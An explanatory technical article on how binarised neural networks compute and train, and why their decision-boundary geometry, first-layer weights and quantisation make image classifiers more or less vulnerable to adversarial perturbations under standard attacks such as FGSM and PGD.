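# Adversarial examples against binarised neural networks: how vulnerable the networks are and what explains it

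## How a binarised network computes, and what it means to fool one

A binarised neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and activations take only two values, +1 and −1. The weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and the activations are the outputs its units pass from one layer to the next. An ordinary, full-precision network stores both as floating-point numbers, usually of 32 bits each. Cutting 32 bits to one makes a network much smaller and faster, and engineers developed BNNs for phones, vehicles and other devices with little memory or power to spare. Like other image classifiers, BNNs are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify them. Whether binarising a network makes it easier or harder to fool depends partly on the network's arithmetic and partly on how we define "easier".

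### One binary layer

Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products to get its pre-activation. When every input and weight is +1 or −1, a product is +1 where the two agree and −1 where they differ, so the sum can be found by counting agreements. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) did the counting with two machine operations that take little compute. If the bit 1 stands for +1 and the bit 0 for −1, XNOR returns 1 wherever two bits match, and a bit count adds up the ones. If k of a unit's n inputs agree with their weights, the pre-activation is k − (n − k), or 2k − n.

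Here is a unit with five inputs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Weight | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Product | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| XNOR of the bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

There are three agreements, so the pre-activation is 2 × 3 − 5 = +1.

Batch normalisation then shifts and rescales the pre-activation a with constants fixed in training, giving γ·(a − μ)·i + B. Here μ is the average pre-activation, i is one over its standard deviation, and γ and B are a learned scale and shift. Suppose μ = 0.6, i = 0.5, γ = 1 and B = −0.4. The pre-activation of +1 then becomes −0.2. Finally, the sign activation outputs +1 for zero or more and −1 for anything less, so this unit outputs −1.

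When they built BNN hardware, Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues pointed out in *FINN* (2016) that a trained unit can skip most of this calculation. The output switches where the normalised value crosses zero, which happens when the sum reaches the threshold τ = μ − B/(γ·i). In the example τ is 1.4. Five products of ±1 can sum only to −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5, so the unit outputs +1 when at least four inputs agree with their weights and −1 otherwise. A negative γ reverses the comparison, which flipping the signs of the weights corrects. Each unit in a binary layer therefore counts agreements and compares the count with its own threshold.

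The first and last layers do not fit this scheme. An image arrives as graded pixel values, and the final layer has to produce logits, the raw class scores, which must differ by more than their sign. Courbariaux and colleagues kept the first layer's weights binary but gave it 8-bit inputs, which they split into eight sets of bits and recombined with powers of two. Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, left the first and last layers in full precision because binarising them gives little speedup, and this became the usual practice. A processor that handles 64 binary operations per clock cycle speeds up a convolution, the sliding weighted sum used in image networks, by a factor of about 64m/(m + 64), where m is the number of weights in one filter. A filter of 3 × 3 positions over 256 channels has 2,304 weights, which gives a factor of 62. With three channels and a single position,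 the factor is about 3. The first layer of an image network has only three channels (red, green and blue), and the last has filters of a single position. The first layer matters a good deal to an attacker because it accepts graded numbers, so a change to the pixels can be very fine even though everything behind that layer is binary.

### What binarisation saves, and what it costs

In practice, binarising a network shrinks it less than 32-fold, even though one bit replaces 32. Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) report in *BreakingBED* that a full-precision ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, takes up 46.72 MB and its XNOR-Net version 4.14 MB, a factor of about 11. Much of the shortfall comes from the layers left in full precision.

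The reported speedups also need careful reading. Rastegari and colleagues measured a 58-fold speedup on a CPU, but only for one convolution and excluding the time spent allocating and reading memory. On a graphics processor, Courbariaux and colleagues ran a whole network seven times faster than with a baseline program they called unoptimised. The fairest of these figures is probably the 3.4-fold speedup of their binary matrix multiplication over cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library.

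Binarising a network makes it less accurate, but the loss shrinks as the network grows. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Umuroglu and colleagues found that a binary network with 128 units per layer had an error rate of 6.58%, against 2.70% for a floating-point network. With 4,096 units per layer, the rates were 1.17% and 0.91%. A binary network needed between 2 and 11 times as many parameters and operations to match the accuracy of a floating-point one.

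### Binary weights alone

Some networks have binary weights but ordinary activations. *A Review of Recent Advances of Binary Neural Networks for Edge Computing* (2020) distinguishes two early methods. BinaryConnect binarises only the weights, and its successor, BinaryNet, also binarises the activations. The difference in accuracy is slight on small images. Courbariaux and colleagues list errors of 9.90% for BinaryConnect and 10.15% for BinaryNet on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

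On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories and larger photographs, binarising the activations reduces accuracy more than binarising the weights. Rastegari and colleagues tested both versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. With binary weights alone it named the right category for 56.8% of images, level with the 56.6% of the full-precision original. With binary activations too, accuracy fell to 44.2%. For ResNet-18 the figures were 69.3% in full precision, 60.8% with binary weights and 51.2% with both. A decade of work has narrowed that gap, and *SURGE* (2026) reports 62.0% for a ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations. Binarising only the weights also saves less time than binarising both. It makes the network about twice as fast, and no faster on processors that already multiply and add in a single cycle.

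The type of activation also matters for attacks. A network with binary weights and ordinary activations still responds gradually when a pixel changes, so its gradients are informative, whereas a network with sign activations, the only kind called a "BNN", responds in jumps. A finding about one kind may not hold for the other.

### Training when the gradient is zero

A network learns by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss, a number that measures the network's error, would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work directly with the sign function, which is flat on both sides of its single jump. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so any gradient that passes through it is too.

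The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator. The network applies the sign function on the forward pass, but training treats it as the identity on the backward pass, so the gradient passes through unchanged. Courbariaux and colleagues also set the gradient to zero wherever the input r to the sign function lies outside the range from −1 to +1. Their networks performed significantly worse without this cut-off. *SURGE* identifies two faults in the estimator: the substitute gradient does not match the function it stands for, and information is lost outside the cut-off. It still describes the estimator as the general method for training BNNs.

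Binary weights cause another difficulty, because a weight that can only be +1 or −1 can't change by a small amount. The training program therefore keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, adds the small updates to the copy, and uses only the copy's sign in the forward pass. If a copy starts at 0.30 and each update subtracts 0.01, the binary weight stays at +1 for thirty updates and flips to −1 on the thirty-first. The program also clips the copies to between −1 and +1, because they would otherwise grow without affecting the binary weights. It discards the copies after training.

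In *Latent Weights Do Not Exist*, Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) argue that the size of a weight's real-valued copy measures only inertia, meaning how much contrary evidence it takes to flip the binary weight. They put the copies back into trained networks, which should have raised accuracy if the binary weights were approximations of them, but accuracy stayed about the same or fell. The copies therefore don't form a better full-precision network, and an attacker has to deal with the binary one.

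Many designs use a scaling factor to reduce the error that binarisation introduces. Rastegari and colleagues looked for the binary filter B and the positive number α that minimise the squared error between α·B and a real-valued filter W. The best B is the sign of W, and the best α is the average absolute value of the entries in W. They computed a second factor for the inputs in the same way, but dropping it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. *XNOR-Net++* (2019) merged the two into one factor that the network learns. The factors may matter less than these papers suggest. *Elastic-Link for Binarized Neural Network* (2021) cites a 2019 result that they add no accuracy when batch normalisation follows each convolution, but finds that they still matter for 1×1 filters. The 2019 result makes sense because normalisation divides out any constant that multiplies the whole sum.

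### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Let C be a classifier, x an input and y its correct label. An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which C(x + δ) ≠ y and the perturbation δ is no larger than a budget ε. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if it must produce a particular one.

The size of δ is measured with a norm. The L∞ norm is the biggest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget lets an attacker alter every pixel at once as long as each change is small. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an L2 budget allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of BNNs under attack, used budgets of 0.03 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, where each image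 has 3,072 values. Changing every value by 0.03 gives an L2 distance of about 1.66, more than three times the L2 budget.

Changes too small to notice can fool a network because their effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument for a single weighted sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. This effect grows with n, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In a first layer with weights of ±1, m is 1, so a unit that takes in all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has its sum shifted by 78.4 when ε is 0.1.

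### How attackers search

A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the argument above. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.1, this made a full-precision network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 test images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, points out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

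Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind, usually starting from a random point within the budget. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back inside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from full-precision networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the conjecture depends on informative gradients, which networks with sign activations may not provide.

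The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network choose the class the attacker wants. It minimises the size of δ plus a penalty equal to the amount by which the best competing logit exceeds that class's logit. Once that class has the highest logit, the penalty is zero and the attack only has to shrink δ. The attack has no built-in budget, so Zhao and colleagues imposed one on its results to compare it with FGSM and PGD.

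Black-box attacks don't use the target network's weights or gradients. A score-based attack uses changes in the network's class scores; SPSA, for instance, estimates a gradient from the scores of randomly perturbed copies of the image. A decision-based attack uses only the final label, and typically searches along the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Both need many queries; Zhao and colleagues allowed between 5,000 and 10,000. A transfer attack creates adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes.

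### Three meanings of "easy to fool"

Calling a network easy to fool can mean that a small change to an input is enough to change its classification. Minimum distortion measures this as the distance from an input to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. It depends only on the network and the input. "Easy" can also mean that finding such a point takes little computation, counted in gradient steps, queries or hours. Most papers instead report how often a particular attack succeeds within a particular budget. The usual figure is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

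The five-input unit shows that an attack can fail even when a small change would fool the network. Suppose an attacker can flip the unit's inputs and wants to change its output from −1 to +1. Flipping either input 2 or input 3 is enough, which is the smallest possible change. FGSM still fails, because the true gradient is zero and the attack never moves. If the attacker uses the straight-through estimator on the same unit, the gradient has the same signs as the weights and immediately singles out inputs 2 and 3. Trying the five flips one by one would also work, but blind search becomes infeasible with thousands of inputs and flips that only work in combination.

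A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance, but a failed one doesn't prove that none exists within the budget, because the search may have missed it. This happens under gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples lie nearby. Adversarial accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the best possible attack. Papers on BNNs have used "robust" in more than one of these senses, and their findings conflict.

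## How binarisation changes the decision boundary

The minimum distortion of an input depends on where the decision boundary lies. Sign activations make the boundary out of flat pieces and keep the network's output constant between them. Binary weights restrict the orientations these pieces can have, and the allowed orientations favour an attacker who can change every pixel slightly.

### Cells with a constant output

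In a network whose first layer consists of sign units connected directly to the pixels, each unit computes w·x, the weighted sum of the pixels, and outputs +1 if the sum reaches its threshold t and −1 otherwise. The inputs for which w·x equals t form the unit's threshold surface, which separates the inputs that produce +1 from those that produce −1. With two pixels this surface is a straight line, with three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions.

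A layer of such units therefore cuts the space of possible images into regions with flat walls, known as cells. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) describes each cell by its sign vector, a list of pluses and minuses that records which side of each hyperplane the cell is on. In a BNN, the first layer outputs exactly this sign vector. The later layers therefore compute the same result for every image in a cell, so the logits are constant across the cell and can change only at a wall.

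Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021) prove in *Neural networks with linear threshold activations* that this holds at any depth. Their units output 1 or 0 instead of +1 or −1, but the proof depends only on where the outputs switch, so it covers both cases. They show that a unit can switch only at inputs where some unit in the previous layer switches. It follows, layer by layer, that every switch in the network happens on a threshold surface of the first layer. Later layers only determine the label of each cell bounded by these surfaces, so the decision boundary consists of the pieces of surface that separate cells with different labels.

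*Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (2026) gives a standard bound on the number of cells. M hyperplanes cut a space of D dimensions into at most C(M,0) + C(M,1) + … + C(M,D) cells, where C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of M. Two lines, for example, cut a plane into at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 cells. If there are no more units than pixels, the bound equals 2 to the power M, one cell for every possible pattern of signs. A first layer of 128 units over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image can therefore produce up to about 3 × 10³⁸ cells. A BNN's output is constant within each cell, but the cells can be small enough that a tiny change moves an image from one to another.

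This picture holds only if every route from the pixels to the logits passes through sign units. It still holds when the first layer's weights are in full precision, because a threshold on a real-valued weighted sum is still a flat surface. It also holds with max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring sums, because the largest sum reaches a threshold exactly when at least one of them does. It can fail in a ResNet, which uses shortcut connections to carry values past some layers and add them back in later. Khalife and colleagues study threshold networks with a shortcut from the input to the last layer, and in these the output varies linearly within each cell. Similarly, if a binarised ResNet's shortcuts carry real numbers, its logits can change gradually inside a cell, and its decision boundary can run through the cell.

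The usual definition of a decision boundary also needs adjusting for BNNs. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores tie. In a BNN, one logit can jump past another at a wall without the two being equal, and if the logits are whole numbers, they can tie throughout a cell. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) avoids both problems by defining the boundary as the set of points whose every neighbourhood contains two inputs with different predictions.

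### Two units on a square

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Every possible image is then a point in a square, with x₁ running from left to right and x₂ from bottom to top. Unit A has weights +1 and +1 and a threshold of 1, so it outputs +1 when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. Its threshold surface is the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. Unit B has weights +1 and −1 and a threshold of 0, so it outputs +1 when x₁ is at least as large as x₂. Its surface is the other diagonal. Together the diagonals cut the square into four triangles:

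| Triangle | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1 |
| Top | +1 | −1 |
| Left | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | +1 |

A second-layer unit that outputs +1 only when both A and B do computes a logical AND. It gives the right-hand triangle one label and the other three triangles the other. The decision boundary is a V lying on its side, with its point at the centre of the square and its arms running to the two right-hand corners. A or B still switches across the left halves of the diagonals, but the label is the same on both sides. A network that only adds up the outputs of a single layer of threshold units can't produce such a shape. Khalife and colleagues prove this for a square, whose sides end at its corners, whereas the lines along which such a sum changes extend indefinitely. A second layer of threshold units removes the unwanted parts of these lines.

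The image with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6 lies in the right-hand triangle. If an attacker raises x₂ to 0.8, the output doesn't change, but at 0.91 unit B flips and the label changes. Nothing in the output before the flip indicates that the label is about to change.

The image with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.55 lies in the left-hand triangle, close to A's diagonal. Raising both pixels by 0.025 moves it to that wall, but the triangle on the other side has the same label, so the attacker has to flip both units to change the label. The smallest change that does so moves the image to the centre of the square and changes x₁ by 0.1, four times the distance to the nearest wall. The distance to the nearest first-layer threshold is therefore only a lower limit on the minimum distortion, which also depends on how the later layers label the cells.

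### The distance from an input to a threshold

If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, a unit's sum w·x changes by w·δ. To flip the unit, this change has to cover the margin |w·x − t|, the distance between the sum and the threshold t.

Under an L∞ budget the attacker does best with the FGSM step, which shifts the sum by ε·‖w‖₁. The L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is m·n in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. The smallest ε that reaches the threshold is therefore

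|w·x − t| / ‖w‖₁.

Under an L2 budget the attacker does best by moving the image straight towards the threshold surface, along the direction of w. A step of length ε in that direction shifts the sum by ε·‖w‖₂, so the smallest distance is

|w·x − t| / ‖w‖₂.

For unit B and the image at (0.9, 0.6), the margin is 0.3, the L1 norm is 2 and the L2 norm is about 1.41. The L∞ distance is therefore 0.3/2 = 0.15, and the attacker can reach the boundary by moving both pixels to 0.75. The L2 distance is 0.3/1.41, or about 0.21. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use the same two expressions for linear classifiers in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. They note that if pixel values have no limits, FGSM is the optimal L∞ attack on such a classifier and DeepFool is the optimal L2 attack. DeepFool approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of the approximation.

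### Weights of equal size

The L∞ distance shrinks as the L1 norm grows. A fair comparison between units holds the L2 norm constant, because otherwise multiplying all the weights by a constant could change the L1 norm. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so (‖w‖₁/n)² is at most ‖w‖₂²/n, and ‖w‖₁ is at most √n·‖w‖₂. The L1 norm reaches this maximum only when all n weights have the same size, as weights of ±1 do. Among units with the same L2 norm and margin, the ±1 unit therefore takes the smallest L∞ change to flip.

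Suppose a unit takes in 784 pixels, has a margin of 20 and has weights with an L2 norm of 28:

| Weights | L1 norm | L∞ distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All +1 or −1 | 784 | 0.026 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | about 626 | 0.032 | 0.71 |
| 78 weights of size 3.17, the rest zero | about 247 | 0.081 | 0.71 |

On a scale of 256 grey levels, an L∞ change of about 6.5 levels flips the ±1 unit, compared with about 8 for the Gaussian unit and 21 for the sparse unit. The L2 distance is the same for all three, so the ±1 unit is more vulnerable only to an attacker who spreads the change over many pixels.

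This result is linked to an older defence of binary weights. *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (2017) points out that replacing a random vector with its signs turns it by about 37°, a small angle in a space where two random vectors are usually almost at right angles. Binarising weights therefore preserves much of what a unit computes. The cosine of 37° is 0.80, which is also the ratio of 626 to 784. The two match because the cosine of the angle between w and its signs is ‖w‖₁/(√n·‖w‖₂), the ratio of the L1 norm to its maximum for a given L2 norm. The further binarising turns a weight vector, therefore, the more it adds to the unit's exposure to L∞ changes.

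### What limits the argument

The formulas don't account for the minimum and maximum values a pixel can take. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, report that 81% of the pixels in MNIST's test images are exactly 0, so an attacker can only brighten them. If half of those pixels would have to get darker to help the attack, the attacker can't use about 40% of the image, and the ±1 unit's distance rises from 0.026 to about 0.043. The distances for the other two kinds of weights rise by about the same factor, so the order of the three doesn't change.

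The argument also requires inputs that can change by small amounts, so it usually applies only to the first layer. After the first sign activations, every input is +1 or −1 and can change only by flipping. Equal weights make a unit harder to attack with flips. Flipping one input of a unit with ±1 weights shifts the sum by 2, so removing a margin of 20 takes at least ten flips. With the Gaussian weights in the table, an attacker who could flip the inputs with the largest weights first would need about four.

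When inputs are 0 or 1, the size of the weights sometimes doesn't matter. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, study threshold units with such inputs and measure robustness as the number of inputs one must flip to change the output. One of their examples has weights of 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a threshold of 0.52. Changing the weights to +1, +1 and −1 and the threshold to 1 gives the same output for all eight possible inputs, and therefore the same robustness. With graded inputs, the two versions would have different threshold surfaces.

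Binary weights in the first layer may do more harm because they cannot be zero than because they all have the same magnitude. Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on a linear classifier's accuracy under an L∞ attack that is proportional to w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/‖w‖₁, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified images of the two classes. Weights on pixels that hardly differ between the classes increase the denominator and add almost nothing to the numerator. Real-valued weights on these pixels can be zero, but ±1 weights must be as large on the blank border of an MNIST digit as on its strokes, and an attacker can exploit this by brightening the border slightly.

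For example, suppose two classes differ by 0.6 in each of 100 pixels and not at all in the other 684, and the threshold lies halfway between the class averages. A unit with weights of ±1 on the 100 useful pixels and zero elsewhere has a margin of 30 for an average image and an L∞ distance of 0.3. If the other 684 weights must also be ±1, and the threshold is shifted to offset their contribution to the sum, the margin is still 30 but the L∞ distance falls to 0.038. The L2 distance also falls, from 3.0 to about 1.1, so the attacker needs a smaller change in both norms.

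Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, tends to make real-valued weights sparser. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) explains that to limit the effect of L∞ changes on a linear network, training has to reduce the L1 norm of the weights, which tends to set many of them to zero. It reports sparser weights in nonlinear networks as well. Training can't reduce the L1 norm of a unit with ±1 weights, because that norm always equals the unit's number of inputs. It can still enlarge the margin by changing the signs and the threshold.

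Guo and colleagues came closest to testing the argument. They trained ten linear classifiers to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, with an accuracy of 99.17%, then repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. As the weights became sparser, accuracy under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 rose, while the L2 distance stayed about the same or fell slightly, from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round. The two formulas predict this pattern. A failed attack is unlikely to explain it, since a linear classifier's gradient is exact.

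The pattern was less clear in networks with hidden layers, where moderate pruning raised both measures and heavy pruning could lower them. In LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, removing 99% of the weights reduced accuracy under FGSM from 78.9% to 67.9% and the L2 distance from 2.72 to 1.74. A formula for a single unit doesn't determine how a whole network behaves, partly because later layers can amplify or absorb a change.

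Guo and colleagues tested sparsity, and no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of equal-sized weights. Such an experiment would need to compare networks with matched margins that differ only in whether the first layer's weights are binary or real-valued, and measure each unit's distance exactly in both the L∞ and L2 norms. If the real-valued weights were roughly Gaussian, then by this argument binarising them should cut the L∞ distance by about a fifth and leave the L2 distance unchanged.

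Margins depend on training, and differences between them could easily hide an effect of that size. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track the average distance from 1,000 images to the decision boundary while a convolutional network learned to classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined, even late in training when the error was already low. Adversarial training considerably reduced the decline. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues compared ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or the accuracy did.

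Both studies used full-precision networks, and their methods don't transfer directly to BNNs. DeepFool needs gradients, which are zero inside a cell, and the curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured is zero on every flat piece of a BNN's boundary. Shi and colleagues avoided gradients by converting threshold networks into logical circuits, from which they could calculate robustness exactly. They found that two networks trained on the same handwritten digits could both be very accurate but differ widely in robustness. Their networks had real-valued weights, but the result shows that sign-like activations don't determine the distance to the boundary.

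### Counting the thresholds within reach

If a change that crosses no threshold has no effect, we can prove an input safe by counting the thresholds an attacker can reach. Coutinho and colleagues do this for weightless neural networks, which store patterns in lookup tables instead of learning weights. Such a network compares each pixel with a few fixed thresholds. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel value of 0.7 becomes the bits 1110. The network then divides the bits into groups and looks up each group in a separate table for every class. A class scores one point for each group whose pattern occurred in its training images, and the network predicts the class with the most points.

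Let H be the number of thresholds that lie within ε of the value of the pixel they apply to. An L∞ change of at most ε can then alter no more than H bits. For example, if two pixels have values of 0.34 and 0.74 and ε is 0.07, the first can reach the threshold at 0.4 and the second the one at 0.8, so H is 2. If H is 0, the prediction can't change. Otherwise, let q be the number of groups that contain a bit the change could alter. Each of these groups can take a point from the leading class and add a point to a rival, so the prediction is safe if the leading class is more than 2q points ahead. This proof covers the standard version of these networks, but not the variants that compress their tables.

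The same count works for the first layer of a BNN, where a unit is within reach if its margin is no larger than ε·‖w‖₁. The result is much less reassuring, however, and the count will rarely be zero, because a ±1 unit adds up 784 pixels that can each move by ε, whereas each threshold in the weightless network applies to only one. With ε = 0.1, the unit's sum can shift by up to 78.4, almost four times the margin of 20 in the earlier example. An attacker can't necessarily flip all the units within reach at once, since they may require opposite changes to the same pixel.

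Coutinho and colleagues also tested how the number of thresholds affects attacks on MNIST. Random noise lowered the accuracy of a standard network with four thresholds per pixel only slightly, from 94.80% to 94.71%. They then used simulated annealing, a search that tries random moves and gradually stops accepting bad ones, to push single pixels just across a threshold. After attacks with an L2 budget of 3, the network misclassified 62.0% of 200 test images when it used one threshold per pixel, 75.5% with two, 90.0% with four and 95.0% with six. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%. The search stopped after 5,000 steps, so the real advantage of using fewer thresholds may be smaller than it appears here.

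The position of the thresholds matters as much as their number. One variant, BTHOWeN, places them where each pixel's values are most common in the training images. Random L∞ noise of size 0.1 cut its accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. When Coutinho and colleagues spaced the same number of thresholds evenly, accuracy was 94.16% without noise and 94.33% with it. Both versions turn pixels into bits, so stability depends on the gap between the data and the nearest thresholds, not on discreteness alone.

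### Rounding the weights of a trained network

Another way to study the effect of binarisation is to reduce the precision of a trained network step by step and see how the boundary moves. Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, did this with a small network for recognising digits. Its activations stayed smooth, and only its weights lost precision. The distances are first-order estimates from the gradient, and the table gives the value below which the closest tenth of the images fall:

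| Weights | Accuracy | Estimated distance, closest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 97.6% | 0.181 |
| 8 bits | 97.6% | 0.180 |
| 4 bits | 97.3% | 0.185 |
| 3 bits | 96.4% | 0.131 |
| 2 bits | 87.8% | 0.045 |

Reducing precision as far as 4 bits moved the boundary without bringing it closer to these images. At 3 bits the boundary was clearly closer, although accuracy had fallen by only about one percentage point. At 2 bits the distance was a quarter of its original value, and the boundary near a typical image had turned by about 33°. The 2-bit network also misclassified one image in eight, so the shorter distances partly reflect a worse classifier.

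Kiselev also mapped the boundary on a two-dimensional slice through the input space. He laid a grid over the slice, marked the squares that the boundary passes through and compared the maps before and after rounding. At 8 bits, 43% of all the marked squares were marked on only one of the two maps, even though no test image had changed its label. At 4 bits the figure was 97%. These numbers overstate the movement, because a thin line that shifts by one square no longer overlaps its old position. At 8 bits the label had changed at only 0.6% of the grid points.

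The study didn't include 1-bit weights or any attacks, and engineers train BNNs with binary weights from the start rather than rounding a finished network. The nearest equivalent in the study is a set of small CIFAR-10 networks that Kiselev fine-tuned with both weights and activations rounded. At 4 bits, their accuracy stayed within his tolerance, but they classified 16.7% of test images differently from the full-precision original. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't mean a similar boundary, and one can't infer a BNN's minimum distortion from that of its full-precision counterpart.

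## How a small change grows from layer to layer

Once an attacker has flipped a first-layer unit, the later layers can absorb the change or pass it on to many more units. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, argued that low-precision networks are easier to fool because of error amplification, in which a small change to the image becomes a larger relative change in each successive layer and rounding enlarges it further. Their networks had rounded activations but full-precision weights, so none was a BNN, and the argument needs some adapting before it applies to sign activations.

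### When rounding removes a change and when it enlarges it

Lin and colleagues used an activation called ReLU6, which outputs zero for negative sums, leaves sums between 0 and 6 unchanged and caps larger ones at 6. They then rounded the result to evenly spaced levels, two with 1 bit and 32 with 5 bits. With 3 bits, there are eight levels from 0 to 6, spaced 0.857 apart. An activation of 1.0 rounds to 0.857. If an attack raises it to 1.2, it still rounds to 0.857 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 1.3, it passes the midpoint between two levels and rounds to 1.714, so a change of 0.3 becomes 0.857.

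Rounding the activations didn't work as a defence, although rounding the pixels of an image is fairly effective. To find out why, Lin and colleagues made adversarial versions of 128 CIFAR-10 images, with budgets from 1 to 8 grey levels out of 255, and compared the activations after the first convolutional layer of a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with extra channels. They measured the normalised distance, which is the L2 distance between the clean and the attacked activations divided by the L2 norm of the clean ones. Rounding to 3 bits reduced this distance for small budgets and increased it for budgets above 3 grey levels. In VGG-16, a plain 16-layer classifier, the distance also grew with depth, and grew more with fewer bits per activation. A change that started small could therefore become large enough by the deeper layers for rounding to increase it further.

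Rounding reduces the L2 distance between clean and attacked activations only if most activations lie well away from the thresholds. Suppose instead that they are spread evenly between thresholds a distance s apart, and an attack shifts each one by a smaller amount d. A share d/s of them cross a threshold, and each of those moves by s. The average change is still d, but the root-mean-square change, which the L2 distance reflects, is √(d·s), which is always larger than d. With s = 0.857 and d = 0.1, it is 0.29, almost three times the original change. Most activations probably did lie well away from the thresholds in the layer that Lin and colleagues examined, since they measured a reduction, but this need not be true of other layers.

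### How much accuracy the low-precision networks lost

The main experiment used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers on CIFAR-10 and an FGSM attack with a budget of 8 grey levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Activations | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% |
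| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% |

Networks at every bit width from 1 to 5 did worse under attack than the full-precision network. The 5-bit result is the strongest evidence, because that network was as accurate as the original on unaltered images but still lost 9.1 points under attack. In VGG-16, the loss at 5 bits was 25.3 points. The 1-bit result is much weaker evidence, because the network got most unaltered images wrong and its 9% accuracy is about what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

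Later papers describe these findings differently. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) write that quantisation can either remove or enlarge a perturbation, depending on its size and the number of bits. This fits the activation distances but not the accuracies, which fell at every bit width. They also write that the original paper used only white-box FGSM, although it includes PGD and black-box attacks. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) cite the original paper in their introduction as evidence that fewer bits help, and a page later as evidence that quantised networks are more vulnerable. The confusion probably arises because the plain networks lost accuracy with fewer bits, while some of those trained with the original paper's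 defence gained accuracy.

The choice of attack is a bigger problem. Elsewhere in the paper, PGD with the same budget cuts the accuracy of a normally trained full-precision network from 94.8% to 1%. Almost every image therefore has an adversarial example within the budget, and the 39.3% that survived FGSM did so mostly because a single gradient step missed it. The table shows that one-step attacks work better on the quantised networks, but not that the minimum distortion needed to fool them is smaller.

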